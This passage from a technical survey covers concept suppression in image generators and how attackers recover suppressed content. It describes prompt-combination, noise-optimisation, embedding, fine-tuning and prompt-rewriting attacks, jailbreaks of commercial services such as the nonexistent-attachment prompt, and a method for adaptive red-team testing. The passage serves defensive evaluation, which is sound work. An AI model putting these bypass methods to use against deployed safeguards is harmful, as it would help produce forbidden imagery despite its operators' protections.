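On its own, this change would also damage related concepts. ACE therefore picks a related character at random from a list, which contained 30 names in the tests on characters, and subtracts that character's guidance from the training target. A separate loss keeps the predictions for such characters close to the original ones.

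The tests covered ten cartoon characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the images and the suppressed character, so lower is better. The edit requests in the second column did not name the character (such as "sunglasses"), while those in the third did (such as "Mickey Mouse running"). The two kinds of edit also used different editing tools.

| Model | New image | Edit without the name | Edit with the name |
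|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| MACE | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| RECE | 0.176 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.310 | 0.245 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.196 |

When the request left out the name, the older methods did almost nothing. ACE did better, but its reduction was only about a quarter as large as for new images. The paper does not give the share of edited pictures in which people could still recognise the character. ACE preserved other characters well, with a similarity of 0.303 against 0.308 for the unedited model. In the nudity test, where models filled in masked parts of a picture, AdvUnlearn did slightly better than ACE.

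Wang and colleagues began these tests with a picture that already showed the target. They did not test a user who starts with a white horse and reaches a zebra in several steps. ACE might stop the last step, since it reacts to the image, but nothing in the earlier steps should trigger it.

An attacker can cancel or reverse part of ACE's protection by combining prompts. If the attacker adds guidance from several prompts with weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, the coefficient of the empty-prompt prediction becomes $1 - \sum_i w_i$. When the weights sum to 1, that prediction drops out of the calculation, and so does the protection ACE adds through it. If the sum is smaller, ACE's change to the prediction pushes the image towards the target. The conditional part of the edit would remain.

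*VisualErase* (2026) also trains the network's predictions both with and without a prompt. It pairs pictures of the target with edited copies that lack it, and trains both predictions to lead to the edited copy. This should avoid ACE's push towards the target at low weights. The paper reports recovery rates at or near zero for celebrities and nudity under several attacks. But the attacks it lists search for alternative text conditions and do not combine separate prompts.

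### What neighbour suppression adds

None of these studies tested neighbour suppression together with a session monitor and an output filter. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) recommends using several defences together because suppressed concepts can return. To estimate the possible gain, suppose prompts with synonyms still produce the target in 20% of images, and an output filter misses 14% of those, as Espresso did for nudity. The target then gets through in 2.8% of such requests. If neighbour suppression lowers the 20% to 4%, the final rate falls to 0.56%.

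This assumes that the two layers fail independently, which may be false. Espresso and Stable Diffusion both rely on CLIP, so a picture or phrase that CLIP represents poorly could get past both layers. Successive prompts can also bypass suppression of the words near "zebra", which may leave the filter as the only remaining defence.

Suppression also makes the filter's alarms less reliable. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures show a zebra, and the filter catches 86% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. About 46% of the pictures it blocks then show zebras. If suppression leaves only 20 zebra pictures, that share falls to about 15%, although the filter has not changed. The developer might reasonably raise the filter's threshold and accept a few more misses to block fewer horses by mistake.

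A developer who has already sorted the lists of neighbours into concepts to suppress and concepts to keep could give both groups to a filter like Espresso, with synonyms on the unacceptable side and horses and donkeys on the acceptable side. Das and colleagues suggest comparing an image with several concepts at once but did not test this.

How widely a developer should suppress a concept then depends on which other defences will be in place. On a hosted service with a good output filter, a developer can choose a narrow edit that leaves images of horses intact, and rely on the filter to block the zebras that the model still generates. A developer who publishes the weights has a stronger reason to accept some damage to images of horses, because anyone with a private copy can remove the filter and the monitor.

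## Do reported gains hold when the attack changes?

Papers on suppression usually report success rates for a few attacks, and these rates depend as much on the attack as on the suppressed model. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 under three attacks. The table gives the success rates in percent. Most are multiples of 1/95, so they probably come from 95 prompts, in which case one prompt changes a rate by about one percentage point.

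| Model | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.73 | 90.52 | 90.27 | 94.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 0.00 | 3.40 | 66.31 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 16.84 | 37.89 | 13.68 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 5.26 | 41.93 | 66.31 |
| RECE | 4.21 | 9.47 | 53.08 | 46.31 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 35.79 | 43.15 | 86.31 |
| UCE | 20.00 | 35.78 | 70.52 | 70.52 |

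AdvUnlearn stops almost all attempts from the other two attacks, but concept inversion succeeds against it on two thirds of prompts. STEREO, whose training already includes concept inversion, keeps the success rate of all three attacks at or below 4.21%. The ranking of the other methods also changes with the attack. MACE does better than BARRIER by about 12 points under Ring-A-Bell, but worse by about 53 points under concept inversion.

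Even the same attack on the same method can give different results in different papers. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn on 21.1% of nudity prompts in the AdvUnlearn paper, but on only 3.4% here.

The attacks in this section differ in the access they need and in what they vary.

| Attack | Access | What the attacker varies |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Black-box | The wording of the prompt |
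| RISE | Black-box | The strategy for writing prompts |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | White-box | A few tokens added to the prompt |
| Concept inversion | White-box | The text embedding |
| IVO | White-box | The starting noise |
| ReFlux, CSR | White-box | The model's weights |

### Inputs other than text

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on ten everyday classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the images in which an object detector found the suppressed class.

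Besides prompts, they tried two other inputs. One was an embedding learned from a reference picture of the target, as in concept inversion. The other was inverted noise, which the attacker obtains by running the denoising steps backwards from a picture of an airplane. Denoising from this noise should lead to the same picture. The attacker can prepare either input on the suppressed model, which requires white-box access, or on the original public model. The table gives the percentage of images that contain the target.

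| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the target | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the suppressed model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise from the suppressed model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

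Receler, which uses adversarial training, is the clearest case of protection that depends on the attack. Ring-A-Bell prompts do not make the target concept appear more often, but embeddings learned on the suppressed model bring it back in over half of the images, and inverted noise brings it back in almost all of them.

The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the starting noise already contains the picture. Each denoising step computes

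$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\big) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the network's noise prediction and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls as the noise increases. Inversion uses the same formula with $t+1$ in place of $t-1$. Now imagine a network that has learned nothing and always predicts $\epsilon = 0$. Inversion multiplies the latent by a series of fixed numbers, and generation divides by the same numbers, so the airplane comes back exactly. A network that knows nothing about airplanes would score 100% on this test.

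The results with other prompts are more informative. Even when the prompt named the target, which should trigger the suppression, inverted noise from the suppressed model reproduced the target in more than half of the images. With noise from the original model, the rate was at least 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary prompts.

Weng and colleagues also built a defence, IRECE, that finds the part of the latent where the target is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. With noise from the suppressed model and an empty prompt, it cut the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. It runs during generation, so someone with a private copy of the model can leave it out.

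### Changing only the starting noise

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes an attack called IVO. The attacker keeps a prompt that openly names the target and adjusts the starting noise until the suppressed model's predictions resemble the original model's. The researchers tested IVO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nine suppression methods and six targets: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish).

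The IVO attack succeeded on 70.42% of prompts on average, compared with 11.11% for the Ring-A-Bell attack. AdvUnlearn and STEREO, the two defenses that had looked strongest, lost most of their advantage. Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 1.67% of prompts against AdvUnlearn and 2.92% against STEREO, while IVO succeeded on 57.50% and 59.58%.

Part of this gap comes from the number of tries. IVO generates 30 candidate images per prompt from five starting points and succeeds if any image shows the target. The suppressed models sometimes draw the target without any attack, so repeated tries alone would succeed for some prompts. At the rates the paper reports for STEREO without an attack, five independent tries per prompt would succeed for about 15% of prompts, and 30 tries for about 45%. IVO's 59.58% is still higher, but its lead over 45% is smaller than its lead over 2.92%.

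IVO's starting points also came from inverting pictures of the target, which raises the same objection as before. Starting from random noise instead cut its success rate against ESD from 95.42% to 60.83%. The criteria for success were generous. An image counted as Van Gogh's style if that label was among a classifier's top ten, and as nudity if it showed exposed feet or armpits.

### Newer architectures

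Most of these comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kumar and colleagues developed BLOCK for newer models, including the autoregressive generator Infinity. These models pass the text embedding through a small layer before it reaches the main generator. BLOCK replaces that layer with a transcoder, a network that approximates the layer's output while using only a few of its internal features at a time. The developer finds the features that respond to the target's name and changes their output to match what an empty prompt would give.

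The table shows how often Ring-A-Bell succeeded, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 58.08 | 43.44 | 25.21 |
| FLUX.1 | 28.43 | 24.45 | 15.62 |
| Infinity-2B | 36.46 | 25.31 | 21.23 |
| Infinity-8B | 56.34 | 24.43 | 19.78 |

BLOCK is the most robust method on all four models, though on Infinity-8B it is less than five points better than UCE. Attacks still succeed against it far more often than the near-zero rates of AdvUnlearn and STEREO on the older model. Other prompt attacks did better against BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 34.69% of cases and a similar attack, P4D, in 35.61%.

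The low figures for FLUX.1 may be due more to Ring-A-Bell's weakness on this model than to the defences. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* that the attack transfers poorly to FLUX.1. On the unedited model, it produced nudity for 40.36% of prompts, compared with 44.04% for the same prompts without the attack. Ring-A-Bell looks for a direction in the text embedding that represents the target concept. CLIP, the encoder in older models, places related words along that direction. FLUX.1 also relies on a second encoder, T5, where the nearest words to the "nudity" direction included "matter" and "leader". A developer who tested a FLUX.1 model only with Ring-A-Bell could therefore overestimate how well its defence works.

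Kumar and colleagues argue that BLOCK persists under white-box access because text must pass through the replaced layer. That should hold against an attacker who has only the modified model. But the rest of the generator is unchanged, so an attacker who also has the public original could presumably put the old layer back.

### Relearning by fine-tuning

An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tested this on six models that no longer produced images in Van Gogh's style. The researchers froze each model and trained a small LoRA add-on on pictures in that style for 100 steps, using one picture per step.

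One of the six models used CeFlune, the paper's own suppression method. Five attacks that change only the input succeeded less often against CeFlune than against any other method tested, at 23.69% on average. But CeFlune did worst under fine-tuning, where the share of images without Van Gogh's style fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and 0% after 100. ESD, UCE and two other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. AdvUnlearn kept the style out of 72.5% of images, probably because it edits the text encoder and the fine-tuned add-on changed only the U-Net.

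Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, built an attack, CSR, that works on both older and newer designs. It trains the suppressed network to match

$$f_0(z_t,\varnothing) + \eta\,\big[f_0(z_t,c) - f_0(z_t,\varnothing)\big],$$

where $f_0$ is the original model's prediction. This is ESD's training target with the minus sign changed to a plus. For Stable Diffusion, $f_0$ predicts noise, and for FLUX.1 it predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move.

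CSR raised the average success rate for explicit nudity across six suppression methods from 7.60% to 50.47% on FLUX.1 and from 8.60% to 40.29% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It was the strongest attack in all 12 combinations of model and method. But it requires the original model, which can already generate the target concept, so CSR is more useful for testing suppression than for representing a practical threat.

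Jiang and colleagues' attack, ReFlux, fine-tunes 3.57 MB of text-related weights in FLUX.1 for 200 steps. Suppression had reduced the image's attention to the target's words, and ReFlux increases it again. For everyday targets such as soccer and cars, ReFlux raised recognition after suppression with the EraseAnything method from 25.4% to 95.3%. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 92.8% but needed over 20 minutes for each prompt, while ReFlux trains once per concept.

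ReFlux's success at producing nudity differed widely between two studies. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it raised the success rate against MACE from 30.27% to 85.32%. Tae and colleagues also tested ReFlux against MACE on the same base model, but with other prompts and a stricter definition of nudity, and the rate was 2.11% with or without the attack.

### Attacks on deployed services

Customers of an image service usually control only the prompt and any picture they upload. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at White Circle, an AI security company, tested how well attacks work when they use only prompts. In their method, a language model develops general strategies for writing prompts and keeps the ones that work, instead of rewriting single prompts.

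The researchers sent each prompt to the service three times and counted it as successful if at least one of the three images broke the rules. People checked the images behind the main results. RISE succeeded on up to 13% of prompts, including 9.5% for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The news site Infobae reported the highest figure as 13% of attempts, but it is a share of prompts. If 13% of prompts succeed within three images, between 4.3% and 13% of the images break the rules.

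Kharlapenko and colleagues also retested older attacks with stricter judges, and most of the reported success disappeared. The FGPI attack succeeded on 73.3% of 75 prompts when scored by its own style of judge, but on 6.7% when scored by a judge they had calibrated against human labels. SneakyPrompt had reached 18.7% to 27.3% on commercial services in Zhao and colleagues' tests but scored 0% on DALL·E 3 in the retest, though the two studies used different image descriptions and judges.

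Attacks, like defences, can fail outside the setting they were trained in. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained FGPI and another attack against a local model with a lenient output filter, and the attacks succeeded in 8.3% and 13.0% of images, respectively. Both rates fell to 0% when the researchers tightened the filter's threshold without changing the image model.

Unreliable judging can also make a defence look better than it is. NudeNet, an automatic detector used for many of the nudity figures in this section, found only 4% to 8% of the violations that people had confirmed on the better-protected services. It may do much better on Stable Diffusion, where the images are probably more blatant, but a low attack success rate can still mean that the detector missed violations. Human judgement is imperfect too, as the annotators came from the research team and agreed only moderately, even on nudity.

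The results may already be out of date. White Circle later found ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Nano Banana 2.1 "clearly easier" to get past than their predecessors, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. White Circle suggests, without proof, that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have put capability ahead of safeguards. White Circle sells AI security, so it has some interest in alarming results, although the preprint also reports the reassuring finding that most older attacks fail on current services.

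A case from June 2026 shows how little an attacker may need to change. The Indian Express reported that Mindgard, another AI security firm, had examined a harmless-looking request that led ChatGPT to produce sexualised images. The request referred to an attached picture that did not exist, so the prompt contained nothing objectionable for a filter to detect, and the model invented the content. Minor changes to the wording produced violent and graphic images too. OpenAI said it had since added safeguards against similar prompts. The wording changes apparently came before that fix, so the case shows that one flaw had many variants, but not whether any of them still worked afterwards.

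### Does recovery show that the knowledge remains?

Weng and colleagues conclude from their tests that current methods mostly disrupt the link between text and image instead of fully removing the concept. This is almost true by design for UCE, which changes only how the network processes text. For other methods, whether the conclusion holds depends on how much information about the concept the attack itself supplies.

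A short prompt contains no picture, so if a strange string of words makes a suppressed model draw a church, the church must have come from the model. Inverted noise already contains the picture. Learned embeddings fall somewhere between, since people also use them to teach a model about an object from a few photographs. When a learned embedding makes a suppressed model draw an airplane, some of the airplane may have come from the reference picture.

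Fine-tuning can teach a model things it never knew, so a successful attack is weak evidence that the suppressed concept was still in the model. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, ReFlux raised the rate of nudity on the unedited FLUX.1 from 44.04% to 100%, although that model had no suppressed knowledge to recover. Some of the rise on suppressed models could therefore reflect new emphasis on nudity rather than the return of lost knowledge.

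The speed of relearning is better evidence. CeFlune's model went back to drawing Van Gogh's style in most images after 50 training steps, which suggests that it had kept much of the ability. To confirm this, a researcher would need to compare it with a model trained from scratch without the style, which Miksa and colleagues call the gold standard for unlearning. If that model needed 5,000 steps to learn the style, relearning it in 50 would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but if it needed 60, the result would show only that a model familiar with other painters learns Van Gogh's style quickly.

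Whether the model retained a concept or relearned it matters to an artist who wants a style removed from the model. It matters less to a developer who only wants to prevent pictures of, say, churches, because the church appears in the picture either way.

### Open weights and hosted services

Someone who downloads a suppressed model can use every attack in this section, with unlimited tries and no monitoring. A customer of a hosted service normally cannot set the starting noise, enter an embedding or retrain the weights. The 94.4% for Receler with inverted noise is therefore weak evidence about the same model when users can only type prompts. It is more relevant to services that edit uploaded pictures, since some editing tools start by inverting the picture.

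Tests like RISE are the relevant ones for a hosted service, and their results are less extreme. The service can also change its defences after an attack becomes known, as OpenAI did in June. But the customer can't control these changes, and the retests of newer models suggest that an update can weaken protection.

A developer who publishes weights cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. STEREO appeared in 2025 and resisted all three attacks in Miksa and colleagues' comparison. IVO is a later attack, and an attacker can use it on any STEREO model saved before IVO appeared.

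## What must a test against an adaptive attacker include?

Most tests of concept suppression use attacks that existed before the defence did, but real attackers learn what they can about a defence and then choose a method. Two studies from related fields show how much this difference matters.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences meant to stop small changes to a picture from fooling an image classifier, and got past all of them using only well-known tools. Nearly all the original papers had reported tests against adaptive attacks, but many of those tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences of language models. The original papers had reported attack success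 rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks fitted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Those percentages do not apply to image generators, but the mistake in the original tests is just as easy to make when testing them. A developer who has suppressed "zebra" could avoid it by testing in the following order.

### Define the outcome and the neighbours first

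Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often fail to say what a success rate estimates. They ask testers to specify what counts as success, which population of goals the attacker might have, and what conditions the attacker works under. Their examples come from language models, but the argument applies equally to text-to-image models.

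The zebra test needs a written rule for whether a toy zebra, a cartoon zebra or a horse in striped body paint counts as a zebra. The developer should write the rule before looking at any pictures, because afterwards it is tempting to decide borderline cases in the defence's favour. The same document should list related but harmless concepts that the model must still be able to generate, such as horses, donkeys and striped shirts.

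The goals are descriptions of pictures an attacker might want, such as a zebra at a river. They need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in an existing benchmark and found that only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. A careless list of zebra goals might include a zebra crossing, and the test would then wrongly count a picture of a road as a failure.

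It is easy to judge whether an image contains a zebra. For unsafe content, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DREAM* that the true judgment cannot be observed, because it depends on context, culture and personal interpretation. Every automatic detector is a proxy for that judgment.

### Fix the attacker's access, knowledge and budget

A customer of a hosted service and the owner of a private copy need separate tests. The budgets in this table are only examples.

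| | Customer of a hosted service | Owner of a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Can change | Prompts and uploaded pictures | Also the starting noise, embeddings, guidance and weights |
| Has to defeat | Every layer | Only what the attacker cannot delete |
| Knows | How each defence works | The same, plus the weights |
| Budget | 100 images per goal, counting refusals | Several days of computing time |

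The test should give the customer knowledge of the defences, because a secret design can leak and an attacker can often infer it from the refusals. Nasr and colleagues tested one defence that relied on a hidden check. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy added little protection.

They also argue against tightly limiting the attacker's computing power. If a cluster of ordinary processors can break a defence in a day, the defence is not secure in any strong sense. This standard is right for models with published weights. On a hosted service, the number of requests also constrains the attacker, and the test should measure how much this helps the defence.

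*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a stated budget. Its automated attack, BEAP, needs only black-box access and may request at most 100 images per goal. It was tested on five edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nudity as the target and the filters switched off. It succeeded on 97.8% of 200 prompts on average and used about 32 images per prompt, with every failed search counted as 100. Leaving out the failures would understate the number of images needed to attack a well-defended model, because only the easy goals would remain in the average.

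The number of images an attacker must generate also depends on which ones they will accept. When the picture also had to match the original request and look good, average success fell to about 53%. Based on the published figures, that works out to an average of about 87 images per prompt. Reporting success after 1, 10 and 100 images is more useful than giving a single rate.

### Test the whole system and each layer

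A test must attack both the complete service and each layer separately. If attacks on the complete service rarely succeed, the output filter may be the only reason, and the developer needs to know this before publishing the weights or replacing the filter. Testing the layers separately is not enough either, because the same attack can defeat more than one of them.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, gives figures for the overlap. The researchers collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of risky content and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different filters. A prompt counted as a success if a detector flagged at least one of its two images.

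| Filter | Prompts that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0 |
| Keyword list | 11.9 |
| Text classifier | 17.0 |
| Image classifier Q16 | 51.0 |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2 |
| All four | 8.9 |

If the four filters failed independently, about 1.4% of prompts would get past all of them. The measured rate is more than six times as high, probably because a prompt subtle enough to get past one text filter often gets past the other.

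Zhang and colleagues wrote the keyword list to cover the categories in their own benchmark, where it looks like the best single filter. When they ran existing attacks, prompts that replaced the listed words with invented ones got past the keyword list in many categories, though the text classifier usually caught them. Prompts rephrased by a language model got past the classifier more often. The ranking from the fixed list of prompts is therefore weak evidence of which filter would best resist someone trying to evade it.

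The developer should record whether each attempt ended at the prompt filter, at the output filter, or in a delivered picture without a zebra, because the three outcomes call for different repairs. If only the output filter stopped a zebra, that is also a warning that the underlying model can still generate one.

### Include every form of attempt, with a control

Each form of attack can succeed for reasons unrelated to the attack itself, so each needs a comparison that isolates its effect.

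| Attempt | In the zebra test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Requests that name the zebra | The same prompts on the unedited model |
| Neighbouring | Synonyms, names of species, descriptions | Requests for horses, donkeys and striped objects |
| Combined | Several weighted prompts for one image | Each prompt alone, and the same mixture on the unedited model |
| Successive | Edits that lead from a horse to a zebra | The same goal in one request, with as many images |
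| Repeated | Up to 100 images per goal, with changed wording | 100 images from the unchanged prompt |

*UniSAFE* controlled for successive prompts by posing the same goals as single requests and as conversations. Controls for repeated attempts are less common. In the BEAP experiments, ESD produced nudity for 46% of prompts without an attack and 95% with one, but the test generated only one image per prompt without the attack and up to 100 with it. Generating more images from the original prompts would probably have produced some of that increase.

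Chouldechova and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They repeated 160 unmodified requests 50 times each on an older language model, with settings that made its answers vary more. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Most of the specialised attacks in an earlier study had scored below 60% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, based on 392 answers per goal for its own method and one per goal for the rival.

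The developer should also test some combinations of attacks, such as a repeated search for a good sequence of edits. Testing every combination is impossible, so the attackers should choose the most promising ones once they know the defence.

### Let the attacker redesign the attack

The developer then stops changing the defence and hands it over, ideally to people who did not help build it. They look for a weakness in the defence and build an attack that exploits it.

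Running a white-box attack such as UnlearnDiffAtk on the new model is only part of a test against an adaptive attacker. The attack finds new prompts for each model, but its objective and the kind of input it changes stay the same. An adaptive attacker can change both, and can also exploit gaps in the defence, such as a session monitor's lack of any record of earlier sessions.

Tramèr and colleagues describe several habits that made their attacks stronger. They kept each attack as simple as possible, which made it easier to see why an attempt had failed. They attacked the complete defence where they could, but when it had many components they looked for the one or two that mattered. They also checked that the quantity they were optimising tracked the attack's success.

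Huang and colleagues' white-box attack on their own defence would have failed that last check because its objective did not reward unsafe images. The objective of a zebra attack must include the presence of a zebra.

Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that worked on all 13 classifier defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. The later study of language models, by Nasr and colleagues, supports this conclusion. They held a competition in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset. They recommend that researchers spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and then make it easy for others to try.

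If the attackers fail, the developer learns that they did not break the defence with this budget. This result is more informative when the attackers were skilled and had a reason to succeed, but it doesn't prove that the defence is secure. If the attackers succeed and the developer repairs the defence, the test has to start again, because the repaired version is a new defence.

### Automate the search for failing prompts

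Automated red-teaming uses software to look for a system's failures before real attackers find them. Li and colleagues define its aim as finding the set

$$\mathcal{A} = \{\,x : O(G(x)) = 1\,\},$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ is the picture that the complete system returns, and $O$ is the true judge, which gives 1 for a forbidden picture and 0 for a harmless picture or a refusal. Nobody can list this set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens alone. A fixed list of a few thousand prompts is a tiny sample, and usually one that somebody collected by trying other models.

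Fixed lists of prompts are still useful because they take few resources to run, everyone can use the same one, and a developer can rerun it after every update to see whether anything has become worse. But developers can also train against a public list, so a good score may mean only that the model has learned to handle the prompts on it.

Earlier automated methods mostly improved one prompt at a time and started over for the next. DREAM instead trains a prompt generator on results from the whole search and rewards it for variety as well as success. Variety matters because 1,000 successful prompts may all exploit the same weakness. Li and colleagues compared DREAM with ten other methods on five edited models and four filters. They report that its prompts succeeded more often and were about as varied as prompts written by people. The prompts also worked on four commercial platforms whose defences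 were unknown.

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents RPG-RT, an attack method designed to adapt to unknown defences. It trains a language model on a system's responses, including its refusals, and the trained model can then rewrite prompts it has not seen before. The researchers tested it on 19 systems with different protections. On three commercial services, its success rate was at least twice that of any other method they tried.

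BEAP shows why a test should state a budget and include naturally worded prompts. A simple detector of meaningless text flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, 51% of the original prompts from real users, and only 26% of BEAP's. A developer who tested only with Ring-A-Bell might wrongly conclude that such a detector stops attacks in general.

All three methods search for single prompts. They would not find attacks that add guidance from two prompts or change the starting noise unless somebody included those options in the search. The methods can make an adaptive test much broader, but people still have to decide what to search.

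### Hold back goals, attacks and judges

Developers make many choices while looking at test results, even if they never train on the test prompts, so some goals should stay unseen until the defence is final. These goals must differ from the development goals in more than wording. For example, if "a zebra at a river" is in the development set, "a zebra beside a stream" is not a new goal.

A test should also include a kind of attack that the developer did not use to build the defense. PARSE, by Saha and colleagues, repeatedly searches for embeddings that recall the target. It does very well against concept inversion, an attack that also learns embeddings. For nudity, concept inversion succeeded in 3.4% of cases against PARSE, compared with 24.0% without the repeated search. This is good evidence that the search works against the kind of attack it imitates, but weaker evidence about other kinds.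 A developer of such a method could hold back an attack on the starting noise for the test.

The detector that scores the results should also be held back from the attack, because an attack that uses a detector for feedback can learn to exploit that detector's mistakes. Komaei Koma and colleagues used one nudity detector to guide BEAP and another to score the results. Two detectors can still share some errors, so people should also look at a sample of the pictures. Once the developer has changed the defence in response to a held-back set, that set is part of development and no longer provides an independent test.

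### Count images, sessions and goals separately

Suppose the zebra test has 100 goals, five sessions per goal and four images per session, and 66 of the 2,000 images show a zebra. The success rate per image is 3.3%, but the rates per session and per goal depend on how those 66 images are distributed across sessions and goals.

| Distribution of the 66 zebra images | Per image | Per session | Per goal |
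|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered in 30 sessions and 12 goals | 3.3% | 6% | 12% |
| One in each of 66 goals | 3.3% | 13.2% | 66% |

All these rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per image is most useful to a service counting the forbidden pictures it produces. The rate per goal describes what a determined attacker can achieve. For successive prompts, the session is the natural unit, because the earlier pictures are supposed to be harmless. A four-turn attack that always ends with a zebra has a success rate of 100% per session but 25% per image.

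If every image had an independent 3.3% chance of showing a zebra, 20 images for one goal would produce at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-0.033)^{20} \approx 49\%.$$

Real attempts are not independent. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated images from 200 prompts for nudity, first with one fixed starting noise per prompt and then with 20 others. With ESD, 14.0% of the first images showed nudity, as did 12.75% of the later 4,000. Among prompts whose first image showed no nudity, 7% of the later images did. If the 12.75% and 7% figures describe the same set of images, the prompts whose first image showed nudity must have produced it again in roughly 48% of their later images.

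Testing one image per prompt can fairly estimate the average rate but still be a poor guide to which prompts are safe. With Forget-Me-Not, the weakest method in the comparison, prompts that had passed produced nudity in 55% of new images.

The 49% also depends on how much success rates differ between goals. If 3.3% of goals always produce a zebra and the rest never do, 20 tries succeed for no more goals than one try does. For an attacker who simply repeats the same request, 49% is the most that an average rate of 3.3% can give. The developer has to measure the rate per goal, because it can't be calculated from the rate per image.

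A test with no successes also leaves some uncertainty. If the true success rate per goal is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independently sampled goals is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the test can only rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 goals. Testing 300 wordings of each of ten goals would not be enough, because wordings of the same goal are not independent samples of goals. The result also holds only for the attack and budget that the developer used.

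### Correct for the judge's mistakes

Suppose an automatic judge recognises 90% of real zebras and wrongly flags 2% of other pictures. If the true rate per image is $r$, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula gives the rate that the judge will report on average:

$$q = 0.90\,r + 0.02\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{q-0.02}{0.88}.$$

An observed rate of 5% then corresponds to a true rate of about 3.4%, and nearly 40% of the flagged pictures contain no zebra. An observed rate of 2% could occur even if none of the pictures contained a zebra.

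A judge's false positives inflate success rates per goal much more than rates per picture. If the errors are independent, a judge with a 2% false positive rate will flag at least one of 20 harmless pictures with probability $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. With 20 pictures per goal, a model that never draws zebras would appear to fail on about a third of the goals. People should therefore check every picture that decides whether a goal succeeded, as well as a random sample of the others, since checking only flagged pictures would not catch what the judge missed.

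The correction needs the judge's error rates for each model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Suppressed models often produce distorted pictures, and a zebra detector may well make different mistakes on those than on clean ones.

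### Report specificity beside success

A model that draws only grey noise passes every attack test. The developer should therefore also report how well the model still draws each neighbour listed at the start of the test, under the same settings as the attack test. The report should give individual results as well as the average, because good results for teapots could hide that the model can no longer draw horses.

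Farashah and colleagues show why a test should report attack success and image quality together. In their comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, five methods kept average attack success below 5%, and TEA had the best image quality of the five. Every method with a lower (better) FID than TEA left attack success above 30%. Ranking the methods by either measure alone would have put a different method first. But FID and CLIP scores measure general quality, so the comparison does not show how the methods affected concepts closely related to the suppressed one.

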